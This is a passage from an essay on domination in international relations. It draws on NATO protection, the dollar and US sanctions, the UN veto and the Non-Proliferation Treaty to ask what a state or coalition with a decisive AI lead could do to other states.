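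Trump tried again in July, at a NATO summit in Ankara. He said that the United States could remove all its soldiers from Europe, and complained that the refusal to hand over Greenland had hurt his relationship with the alliance. On the flight home, he openly made Europe's protection depend on an ally's territory. When reporters asked about troop levels, he said, "A lot's going to depend on Greenland," according to The Straits Times' *Trump says troop levels in Europe will depend on Greenland, Iran* (2026).

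The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in September. How much Denmark conceded depends partly on what the United States could already do. Under a 1951 pact, revised in 2004, Washington could send more troops if it first informed the Danish and Greenlandic authorities. In January, American negotiators had wanted to remove all remaining limits on the US military presence in Greenland, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026).

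They did not quite get this. The official text, in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It also lets the United States expand its existing base and set up two more. Either side can propose further bases, and a joint committee settles the details by mutual agreement. If the committee cannot agree within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The article provides no further step, so a Danish minister who kept refusing might block a base, or might face the same threats again.

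The agreement between the United States, Denmark and Greenland has no end date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent. If Greenland becomes independent, it must remain in NATO and take on Denmark's obligations under the deal, according to TimesLIVE's *What to know about signed agreement between Trump, Denmark and Greenland* (2026). Greenland's position is similar to that of Gädeke's imaginary rebels, who overthrow a dictator but can build only the state that a strong neighbour will tolerate. Greenlanders may well want to stay in NATO, but a later generation that wanted to leave would need American consent.

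Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov (2026) report in *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and U.S. following months of Trump* that Greenland's parliament approved the agreement in November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The 16 votes were a bare majority of its 31 seats. The Danish parliament had not yet debated the agreement. Later that month, when reporters asked Trump about troops in Europe, he said "But we got Greenland," suggesting that the agreement had softened his position.

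Trump has not obtained Greenland, and Denmark's firmness is good evidence that a protected state can refuse the largest demands. Denmark also passed Pettit's straight-talk test at least once, when its prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, told reporters at the summit in Ankara that an American takeover was not going to happen. According to Semafor's *Trump lashes out at NATO, still wants Greenland* (2026), other leaders there announced arms deals and higher defence spending largely to please Trump, an effort one NATO diplomat called "Trump management".

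### Why countries still ask for protection

Finland and Sweden are the best evidence that protection can be a real choice. Both stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War and for thirty years after it. In January 2022 about three in ten Finns wanted to join. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and by May a poll for the Finnish broadcaster Yle put support at 76 per cent. The Finnish parliament voted 188 to 8 to apply. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, after long delays by Turkey and Hungary.

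The United States did not force Finland or Sweden to join NATO. Both were rich, had capable armed forces, and had long experience of doing without an alliance. They had also watched Trump's first term, so they knew that an American president might treat the promise to defend allies lightly.

Still, the allies were choosing between American protection and facing Russia without it. Accepting protection was sensible, but it is weak evidence of whether they would want it if the Russian threat ended. It also doesn't show how much power the United States has over them once they accept.

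Denmark is harder to interpret. In December 2023 it signed a defence cooperation agreement that gave American forces access to bases in Denmark itself. According to the United Nations' *Agreement on defense cooperation* (2023), it came into force on 1 July 2025. Trump was already demanding Greenland by then, so Denmark was opening its bases to the state that was threatening its territory. A defender could call this proof of how much the Danes valued the alliance, and a critic could say it shows how few alternatives they had, but the agreement contains no evidence for either reading over the other.

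South Koreans can tell pollsters that they would like a different arrangement. In Gallup Korea's August survey of 1,001 adults, 65 per cent wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent did not. A month earlier, the East Asia Institute asked 1,547 adults whether they would support this if the North Korean nuclear threat persisted, and 69.1 per cent said yes. The institute's earlier figures, reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026), show that opinion responds to American promises. Support fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent in 2023, after Washington promised to strengthen extended deterrence, but was back at 71.4 per cent a year later.

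So promises reassure South Koreans, but not for long. Some also want a bomb for reasons other than fear of an invasion. Among those who told Gallup that North Korea posed no real risk of starting a war, 58 per cent still wanted one. Neither question mentioned the possible consequences, which could include sanctions and the loss of American protection. According to The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026), 71 per cent of Americans oppose a South Korean bomb.

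This matters for step 2 of the argument, that dependent states' condition is tolerable. South Koreans have lived under US nuclear protection for seventy years and have prospered, so in one sense they tolerate it. But about two in three say they would like their country to have nuclear weapons, which Washington made their government stop pursuing.

Poland's leaders have sought more nuclear protection. In March 2025 the president, Andrzej Duda, publicly asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland, while the prime minister, Donald Tusk, spoke of seeking nuclear capabilities and was interested in a French offer. In July 2026 Polish and French officials held the first meeting of a nuclear cooperation group, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland and France launch nuclear umbrella talks*. A country that borders Russia may worry more about having too little protection than about depending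 too much on its protector.

### What restrains the protector

The United States also depends on its allies, above all for their bases. During its war with Iran in 2026, several European governments refused to let American forces use their bases or airspace for strikes. They did so while American soldiers were defending them, which would be surprising if the United States had complete control over them. But refusing had consequences. In June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and tied it to how allies had behaved over Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens to Remove All US Troops From Europe as Greenland Fight*. He had already announced in May that 5,000 troops would leave Germany.

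Allies also have to believe that the protector will defend them. As Lake argues, countries stop complying when they no longer expect protection, and the stronger allies may also build their own nuclear weapons. Washington's promises to Seoul in 2023 were partly an attempt to keep South Korea from doing so. One ally's decision might also lead others to follow. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports an American survey suggesting that if either Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, support for doing the same could rise quickly in the other.

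For decades these limits meant that a president who threatened to abandon an ally harmed American interests. They deter only a president who cares about that harm. Trump describes a full withdrawal from Europe as a way to save money, and by late 2026 his repeated threats had already done much of the damage to American credibility. The need for bases remains a stronger limit, as the refusals over Iran showed, although the rights that Washington gained in Greenland mean that it will have to ask for less there in future.

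Europeans have begun to prepare for an American departure. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France could send nuclear-capable Rafale fighters to allied countries. Ten countries have joined in some form, including Britain, Germany, Poland, Sweden and Finland. In RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, the defence analyst Aylin Matlé notes that German troops are to take part in a French nuclear exercise this year for the first time, but complains that the debate lacks near-term steps.

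The French plan is far from a replacement for American protection. France has about 290 warheads, a fraction of the American or Russian arsenal, and has never given its allies an explicit guarantee. The Baltic states, the most exposed to Russia, are not among the ten, and Italy declined to join. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, expects the process to take 10 to 15 years. *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, argues that the plan can succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue, and those rely chiefly on American weapons. Europeans would also struggle to replace American air defence, intelligence and aerial refuelling.

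A French nuclear umbrella would also leave allies dependent on a foreign leader's decision. Fakti.bg's *France is building a nuclear shield for Europe against Russia* explains that the French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons. Germans and Poles cannot vote for him, just as they cannot vote for the American president. A second protector would still help, because if France and the United States both protected Poland, a threat from one of them to leave would be less frightening and so less useful for extracting concessions.

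### Domination and accepted risk

Suppose a man drives his neighbour to work every morning. The neighbour has no right to the lift, so the driver's freedom to stop does not by itself give him power over the neighbour. But suppose there is no bus, the neighbour would lose his job without the lift, and the driver threatens to stop unless the neighbour sells him his garden. The driver is now using the neighbour's dependence to control something unrelated to driving. If nothing prevents him from doing this whenever he likes, he dominates the neighbour.

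Allies under the American nuclear umbrella accept the risk that a president will not fight for them. No treaty could remove that risk, which is frightening but is not domination by itself. The president can also make protection depend on tariffs or territory, and that is domination, at least where the ally has no adequate substitute and the remaining checks are weak. The domination of Denmark was not complete, because it could refuse to hand over Greenland, but it could not make Trump discuss Greenland separately from the defence of Europe.

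How much an ally is dominated therefore depends on how much it would lose by leaving. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and New Zealand lost its American guarantee in the 1980s after it refused visits by nuclear ships. Both managed well enough. Estonia, which borders Russia, could not expect to do the same.

The defender can cite the nuclear umbrella in support of step 1, since it gives one state unchecked power over others in some matters. It also partly supports step 2, because many countries prefer this dependence to the danger they would face without it. But that preference depends on the danger being worse than the dependence. Finland joined NATO because of Russia, and if the United States became so strong that no rival could threaten Finland, the Finns would lose their main reason for accepting American power over them.

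## Dependence on the dollar

Allies accept American protection because they fear another state, but companies and central banks use the dollar mostly because everyone else does. No treaty obliges a Turkish importer to pay a Thai supplier in dollars. A defender of the argument from the existing order can therefore present the dollar as American power that people accept without fear. How strongly this supports the argument depends on what the United States can do to people who use dollars, and on what they could use instead.

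### How American law reaches a foreign payment

Most banks do not hold accounts with one another, so they send money abroad through a correspondent, a bank that keeps an account for them in another country. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a buyer in Azerbaijan who owes dollars to an exporter in Belarus. The buyer's bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase, and the exporter's bank has one at Citibank. JPMorgan takes the money out of the Azerbaijani bank's account and pays Citibank through their accounts at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Citibank then credits the Belarusian bank, which pays the exporter.

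Neither company is American, and the goods may never go near the United States, but the two American banks that handled the money have to obey American law. If the US government put the Belarusian bank under sanctions, Citibank would probably close that bank's account.

The law can also reach the foreigner who sends the money. TransTel, a Singaporean company, worked on energy projects in Iran and paid its suppliers from a dollar account at a bank in Singapore. In 2017 it agreed to pay $12 million over 104 of these transfers, worth about $11 million in total. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, accused TransTel in its *Settlement Agreement* (2017) of having "caused" banks to export financial services from the United States to Iran. The law firm Akin Gump, in *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction of U.S. Sanctions*, points out that OFAC did not allege that any American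 citizens or goods were involved in the deals. Abely and Anderson (2026) conclude that this approach in effect bans any use of the dollar with a sanctioned party, except in cash.

TransTel settled, so no court tested OFAC's theory. Some international lawyers doubt that merely clearing a foreign payment gives a country the right to regulate it. TransTel also had a Singapore dollar account at the same bank, and OFAC could not have made the same accusation if TransTel had paid its suppliers from that account.

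### BNP Paribas

Banks in New York screen payment messages for the names of sanctioned countries, companies and people. BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, evaded these filters for years. According to the facts it admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014), its staff left Sudanese names out of the messages, and its Geneva subsidiary used what employees called "satellite banks". A Sudanese bank would move dollars to a satellite bank's account at BNP Geneva. The satellite bank then sent the same sum through New York, often a day or two later, so the American bank saw only the satellite bank's name.

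BNP Paribas admitted moving at least $8.8 billion for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba between 2004 and 2012. It agreed to forfeit that amount and pay a $140 million fine, which together were the largest financial penalty in any criminal case at the time. The bank also accepted a one-year suspension of direct dollar clearing, mainly for its oil, gas and commodity finance (BNP Paribas, 2014).

The French president, François Hollande, complained to Barack Obama that the penalty was disproportionate. Obama replied in public that American presidents do not interfere in prosecutions. Lovett could find this reassuring, since known rules decided the case rather than the president's mood. On Pettit's account it matters more that the French had no control over the rules. But BNP was hardly innocent. A manager at its Geneva subsidiary called the situation in Darfur a "humanitarian catastrophe" in 2004,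 and two years later the subsidiary was managing the letters of credit for about a quarter of Sudan's exports.

### Secondary sanctions

Paying in euros avoids New York, but the United States can still deter such payments with secondary sanctions. These penalise foreigners for dealing with a target, even when the deal has no connection to the United States. Suppose a German company sells pumps to Iran and takes payment in euros through a German bank. Washington can threaten to close the bank's accounts in New York unless it stops. The bank earns very little from Iran and a great deal from customers who need dollars, so it stops. Washington has sometimes carried out such threats, as in 2012, when it cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the US financial system for providing services to Iranian banks.

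Secondary sanctions are much closer to domination than the charge against TransTel. A German bank can obey every law that Germans voted for and still lose its access to dollars because of a decision made in Washington.

### Seeing and cutting off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how ordinary business decisions create this power. A new bank gains most by joining the network that most other banks already use, so a few hubs end up handling nearly everything. After that, leaving makes sense only if many others leave at the same time. In seeking cheap and reliable payments, the banks also gave the government with legal authority over the hub a way to control its users.

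Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a hub can see what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. It can also cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, a state needs laws and agencies that can act on the hub. American agencies collected enormous amounts of foreign data over the internet, but for years Washington mostly did not cut other countries off, partly because its own laws gave it little power to do so. Some trades have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers for one state to control the market.

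Their main financial case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions. In 1992 it refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist, since it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The programme was secret until newspapers reported it in 2006. Many Europeans protested, but their governments came to accept it because the Americans shared what they found.

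### Iran and INSTEX

In 2012 the United States and the European Union cut Iran's main banks, including its central bank, off from SWIFT. The Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and the EU then banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Regaining access became one of Iran's priorities in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

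Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, against the wishes of the EU. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Financial Messaging Systems*, American sanctions do not bind SWIFT directly, because it is a Belgian company, but Congress had authorised sanctions on messaging services that kept certain Iranian banks. SWIFT suspended the banks, carrying out a policy that its own government opposed, and said that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

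The EU extended a law that forbids European companies to comply with such sanctions, but the companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there after explaining that American banks were involved in more than 90 per cent of the company's financing.

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across the border. Suppose a German firm sells medicine to Iran and an Italian firm buys Iranian pistachios for the same amount. The Italian buyer pays the German seller in euros, and the Iranian medicine importer pays the pistachio farmer in rials through a counterpart institution in Iran. Since the two debts cancel out, no bank has to make a payment to Iran.

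This design worked only if Iran sold enough to Europe to balance what it bought. Its main export was oil, which European companies would not buy for fear of American sanctions. The EU's imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing it, while Iran had complained that INSTEX offered too little. Both may be right, but hardly any European company dared to use the channel even though ten European governments backed it.

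### Russia's reserves

Russia had more warning than Iran. Between 2017 and 2021 its central bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 46 per cent to 16 per cent and bought more euros, gold and Chinese yuan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves, nearly half of the total. Most of the frozen money was in Europe, much of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. American institutions held only about $5 billion.

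Leaving the dollar did not protect Russia, because the issuers of the other major currencies joined the freeze. Russia kept only its yuan and its gold, which was in its own vaults. Washington could have done little to these reserves without its partners. Many governments thought the freeze a fair response to an invasion. Others, with no plans to invade anyone, noticed that access to a central bank's savings abroad depends on the approval of the countries that hold them. From 2022 to 2024 central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year, about twice their typical annual purchases in the previous decade.

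### Judges without credit cards

In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of the year his administration had sanctioned eleven of its judges and prosecutors. Several were citizens of American allies, including France and Canada.

The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his reservation at a French hotel within hours of his booking it. He also had trouble with European banks, which feared losing their own access to dollars.

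These sanctions reach individuals directly, and Gädeke distinguishes this from the domination of a state. Guillou had broken no French law and was doing a job created by treaty at a court in the Netherlands. France objected but could not get him a working credit card. The sanctions do not seem to have changed the court's decisions, and the judges kept working. The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German package.

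### The dollar's position and the alternatives

According to Edward Fishman, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), the dollar is used in nearly 90 per cent of currency trades and makes up 57 per cent of central banks' reserves. The euro is second with about 20 per cent of reserves. The dollar's share of reserves has fallen slowly from around 70 per cent at the start of the century.

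The dollar's share of international payments, by contrast, rose from about 40 per cent by value in January 2022 to about 50 per cent in January 2025, according to SWIFT's monthly figures, although a change in how European banks send messages may exaggerate the rise. Fishman's explanation is that the other members of the G7 had joined in freezing Russia's reserves, so the euro, the pound and the yen looked no safer than the dollar.

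China has built the most developed alternative. Its payment system for the yuan, CIPS, has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. China also has a digital currency and has worked on mBridge, a platform through which central banks can pay one another directly. Fishman thinks these systems are a kind of insurance, which China could expand quickly if the United States cut it off. They are unlikely to replace the dollar soon, because China restricts the movement of capital and foreigners do not trust its courts. A country that moved its payments to CIPS would also enable China to monitor its payments and cut it off.

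The euro is a more attractive substitute for most countries, and the European Central Bank wants to issue a digital version partly to make Europe less dependent on others. But the EU can also freeze foreign assets held there, as it did with Russia's.

### What limits this power

Farrell and Newman stress that overuse limits this power, because every time Washington cuts someone off from the dollar, others have more reason to build a way round. They think allies could do the most damage by leaving, since Europeans control other hubs or could create them. In the meantime, targets can survive at a higher cost. Russia now does much of its trade in yuan and roubles. Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* reports that about $9 billion of Iranian funds still passed through American accounts in 2024, usually by way of foreign companies.

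This limit takes effect slowly. Fishman writes that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor, although officials of both parties have warned against overuse since 2016. Fear of economic pain at home has a quicker effect. In March 2026, after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the Trump administration eased sanctions on Russian and even Iranian oil to bring prices down.

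American law protects foreigners less than Americans. Congress has restricted the president's power to sanction food, medicine and informational materials, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers act. But Fishman says that most of Trump's recent sanctions, including those on the International Criminal Court's judges, are on solid legal ground. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from punishing two American human-rights advocates for working with that court's prosecutor, because this would violate their freedom of speech, but Guillou got no such protection. Fishman wants Congress to exempt more sectors from sanctions and to restrict sanctions on treaty allies, who do not have this protection now.

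### Acceptance or lack of a substitute

Some good evidence here supports step 2, the claim that dependent states' condition is tolerable. A French parliamentary report of 2016 said that Europeans put up with the reach of American law because of shared democratic values and economic interests. In 2019, Farrell and Newman also thought that Europeans gained more than they lost. Dollar users get cheap payments and can find a buyer or seller at almost any time.

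But a state can use the dollar without accepting American power over its users. A driver may cross the only bridge in town every day because it is the quickest way to work. That does not show that he accepts the owner's right to search his car and ban him for visiting the wrong friends. To find out, somebody would have to offer him a second bridge whose owner had no such right, and see which one he used.

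INSTEX came closest to such an offer, but companies avoided it because the United States could punish them for using it, not because of the dollar's merits. European governments chose to keep trading with Iran but could not get their own companies to do so. In this case at least, Europe lacked a usable substitute for the dollar. Most other payments hardly require one, since a company buying Thai rice, for example, has no dispute with Washington and does not need a way around it.

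The record therefore supports step 1 fairly well. The United States has unchecked power over foreigners in some matters, especially through secondary sanctions, although it needs its allies' help in others. The record supports step 2 only for users whom Washington has no reason to punish. Their contentment is like that of a slave whose master is in a good mood, because they cannot know when Washington will find a reason.

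Fishman thinks that AI models could become another American chokepoint if foreign businesses come to rely on them, and the dollar would then be a fair precedent. The dollar is a poorer precedent for AI hegemony, because Washington's power over payments lasts only while foreigners use dollars, which gives it some reason not to drive them away. A state with a decisive lead in AI might not need foreign customers.

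## The United Nations veto and the nuclear treaty

Washington's power over payments grew out of banks' habits rather than a treaty, but nearly every state has joined two treaties that openly give five countries more rights than the rest. Under the United Nations Charter, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can veto Security Council decisions. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the same five may keep nuclear weapons, and no other member may have them. A defender of the argument from the existing order can therefore point out that almost every government has formally agreed to unequal rights.

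### How the veto works

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected for two-year terms. It can order every UN member to impose sanctions and can authorise war. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, such decisions need nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, so only a vote against counts as a veto. Procedural decisions, such as calling a meeting, need nine votes from any members.

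Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list shows that permanent members have vetoed draft resolutions about their own wars. Britain and France vetoed two drafts about Israel's attack on Egypt in October 1956, the day before they joined the attack. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft on Hungary five days later. The United States vetoed one on its invasion of Panama in 1989, and Russia vetoed one on Ukraine the day after it invaded in 2022.

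The great powers would join the United Nations only if they had a veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) says that smaller states objected at the 1945 founding conference in San Francisco, partly because a veto for five countries contradicted the "sovereign equality" promised to all in the Charter. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy. The smaller states gave in and signed, which shows that they preferred a United Nations with a veto to none at all.

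The states that accepted the veto cannot easily abolish it now. Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, and ratification by two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 allows a general conference to review the Charter, but its proposals need the same ratifications. France could therefore stop the other 192 members from abolishing the French veto. The five do sometimes yield on smaller matters. In 1963 only one of them voted for an amendment that enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and left the veto unchanged, but all five had ratified it by 1965.

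*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present*, a tally of 7 April 2026, gives these totals:

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia cast at least two more vetoes by the end of October, one of them jointly with China. The five permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. Security Council Report finds that the United States has used it most often on behalf of Israel, and that Russia has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria since 2011.

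### The search for a Secretary-General

The Security Council recommends a candidate for Secretary-General, whom the General Assembly then appoints. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, but by early December the Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor. In these polls the five permanent members use red ballots, so candidates can see whether a permanent member opposes them.

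According to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, eleven of the fifteen members encouraged Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica in the tenth poll, which is more votes than a recommendation requires. Four discouraged her, including two permanent members. Eight members encouraged Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, and one permanent member discouraged her.

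The Council has not held a formal vote, so these are not formal vetoes. The threat of a veto is enough to keep a popular candidate out, and allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General* notes that permanent members need not explain their opposition in public. The rules specify who may block a candidate but not on what grounds, so this power is largely arbitrary even on Lovett's account. But none of the five can appoint anyone alone. Washington would still need eight other votes and the consent of Moscow and Beijing to appoint a candidate it favoured.

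### Blocking and commanding

A veto lets its holder block collective action but not command others. Similarly, a landlord who can stop the police from coming to a tenant's flat cannot use that power to tell her whom to invite to dinner. She may hardly notice the power if he lives abroad and has no key, but she is at his mercy if he has a violent temper and a key that lets him in.

Russia's veto kept the Security Council from acting against the Russian army as it tried to impose Russian rule on Ukrainians, even though the veto itself gave Russia no power to order them to do anything. Chile loses much less from the same veto because Russia is in no position to invade it. How far the veto exposes a state to domination therefore depends on what else the veto holder or its allies can do to that state. Pettit wants a common international order to protect peoples from one another, but the veto lets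 the five strongest candidates to dominate others block that order's use of force against them.

The distinction is less clear when a state needs the Council's approval. The Soviet Union vetoed Japan's application to join the United Nations in 1952 and again in 1955. In October 1956 the two countries restored relations in a declaration that promised Soviet support for Japan's membership but left the islands Japan claimed in Soviet hands. Japan joined that December. Moscow had used its power to block as a bargaining tool.

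A veto can also keep an old command in force. Several governments had to agree before the Council could impose sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but the sanctions had no end date, so lifting them took a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto alone. American officials said in the 1990s that they would keep the sanctions while Saddam Hussein ruled, although the Council had tied the end of the main ones to disarmament. The Council lifted most of them in 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown him.

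A veto's effect on people depends on what happens if the Security Council decides nothing. Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco controls and an independence movement also claims, had a UN peacekeeping mission for 35 years, partly to prepare a referendum on its future. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that Russia vetoed an American draft in October that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the mission the following April. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, then got only three votes, and the mission's mandate expired the next day. Russia had blocked a resolution that favoured Morocco, but the people waiting for the referendum lost the mission months sooner than they would have under the American draft.

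### Ways round a veto

The main remedy for a veto is the General Assembly's 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto stops the Security Council from acting, nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency session. The permanent members cannot veto the call because it is procedural. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including the use of force, but it cannot require states to carry them out.

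Two crises in the autumn of 1956 tested the procedure in the same week. After the British and French vetoes over Egypt, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and by Christmas the British and French troops had left. The Assembly also called on Moscow to withdraw from Hungary after the Soviet veto, but Soviet troops stayed until 1991. The outcomes differed mainly because the United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain gave way, but would not risk war with the Soviet Union. The Assembly's recommendations mattered when another great power was willing and able to enforce them. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but the war continued.

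Liechtenstein led a more modest reform in 2022. The Assembly now has to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject, and the country that cast the veto can speak first. Speaking is optional, but as of early 2026 every country that cast a veto had chosen to do so, according to Security Council Report. After China and Russia stopped an expert panel from monitoring sanctions on Iran in September 2026, a Chinese diplomat told the Assembly that Washington had caused the impasse by leaving the Iran nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations. These debates cannot override a veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

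Pettit would expect such debates to do some good, because he thinks states lose esteem when they disregard others' freedom. But in 2024, two years after the reform, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most in any year since 1986. Nobody can show whether there would have been more vetoes without the debates.

The campaign to restrain the veto also weakens step 2 of the argument, that dependent states find their condition tolerable. According to Security Council Report, 107 states support a proposal by France and Mexico that the five permanent members stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 130 support a similar code of conduct. France is the only permanent member that supports the proposal, and only France and Britain support the code. Most governments have stayed in the United Nations while asking for a change they have no power to make.

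### The two classes of nuclear state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, the last to qualify, had done so in 1964. Because the cutoff is a fixed date, no other country can qualify, however responsible or powerful it becomes. Amending the treaty would require the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, as amending the UN Charter does. Jaswant Singh called this division of states "nuclear apartheid."

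The treaty's non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections to prove it. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Under Article VI, every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article has no deadline, and no court has been able to enforce it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in such matters. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without considering whether the states had kept their obligations.

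The five have made some progress on disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow probably did more to reduce the number than Article VI did. New START, the last of those agreements to limit the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Unlike the Charter, the treaty has an exit clause. Under Article X, a state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other parties and to the Security Council. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, which it did in 2003. It tested a bomb three years later, and the Council, including China and Russia, voted for sanctions. If a US ally such as South Korea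 left, it would be hurt mostly by losing protection and trade, rather than by anything in the treaty.

The non-nuclear states once had another source of leverage, because Article X gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in exchange for political commitments that included a programme for disarmament. They could then no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear states broke their commitments. Forethought's proposal that a coalition controlling advanced AI should renegotiate its terms after some years would preserve this kind of leverage, as long as the members did not also agree to make the terms permanent.

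Pettit would object less to these promises than to rules imposed from outside, because states signed them and can withdraw. The treaty also gives the five nuclear powers it recognizes no right to direct other states. But together with the veto, it can leave a state with little protection against them. Ukraine joined as a non-nuclear state in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, though it had never had the codes to fire them. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, but Russia could veto that help.

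### Five holders or one

The veto is a poor precedent for one state with unmatched power, because any permanent member can block Council action that another wants. Even if all five agree, they need votes from at least four of the ten elected members to pass a resolution.

These checks apply only inside the Council. The United States and its allies bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, because they expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a resolution granting it. Security Council Report finds that permanent members vetoed only ten drafts in the 1990s, fewer than in any other decade. It calls the United States the dominant power of that period, and says that many countries accepted its predominance while others were too weak to challenge it. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop a state that was able to act alone. An AI hegemon would be able to act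 alone far more often.

Some writers on AI reject the idea that one country must win the race, and instead want international control of the most powerful systems. They concede that a body with such control would be a hegemon, but only in roughly the sense that the Security Council is one, which they do not think is the dangerous sense. They are right that requiring rivals to agree would make abuse less likely, just as Simpson's slave is in less danger from three masters than from one.

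But the Council is also weak because it has no army and must ask members for troops. A body that ran the most powerful AI might not have to ask anyone, and countries outside it would then have to rely on disagreements among its members to restrain it. Those members might easily agree to keep others out. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, while arming opposite sides in Vietnam.

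The effect of a veto would also depend on what the AI did when members disagreed. If it acted only on agreed instructions, any member could block an action. If it enforced a rule until all the members agreed to end it, one member could keep the rule in force for years, as the United States could with the sanctions on Iraq. And if the computers were in one country, that country might ignore the vote.

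States can sign a binding AI treaty without asking the Security Council, which weakens the objection that the United States and China could each block such a body by vetoing the treaty there. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, although France and China did not join until 1992. An AI treaty could also start without one of the leading powers, but it would do little to restrain that power.

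## Control of chips and AI models before any decisive lead

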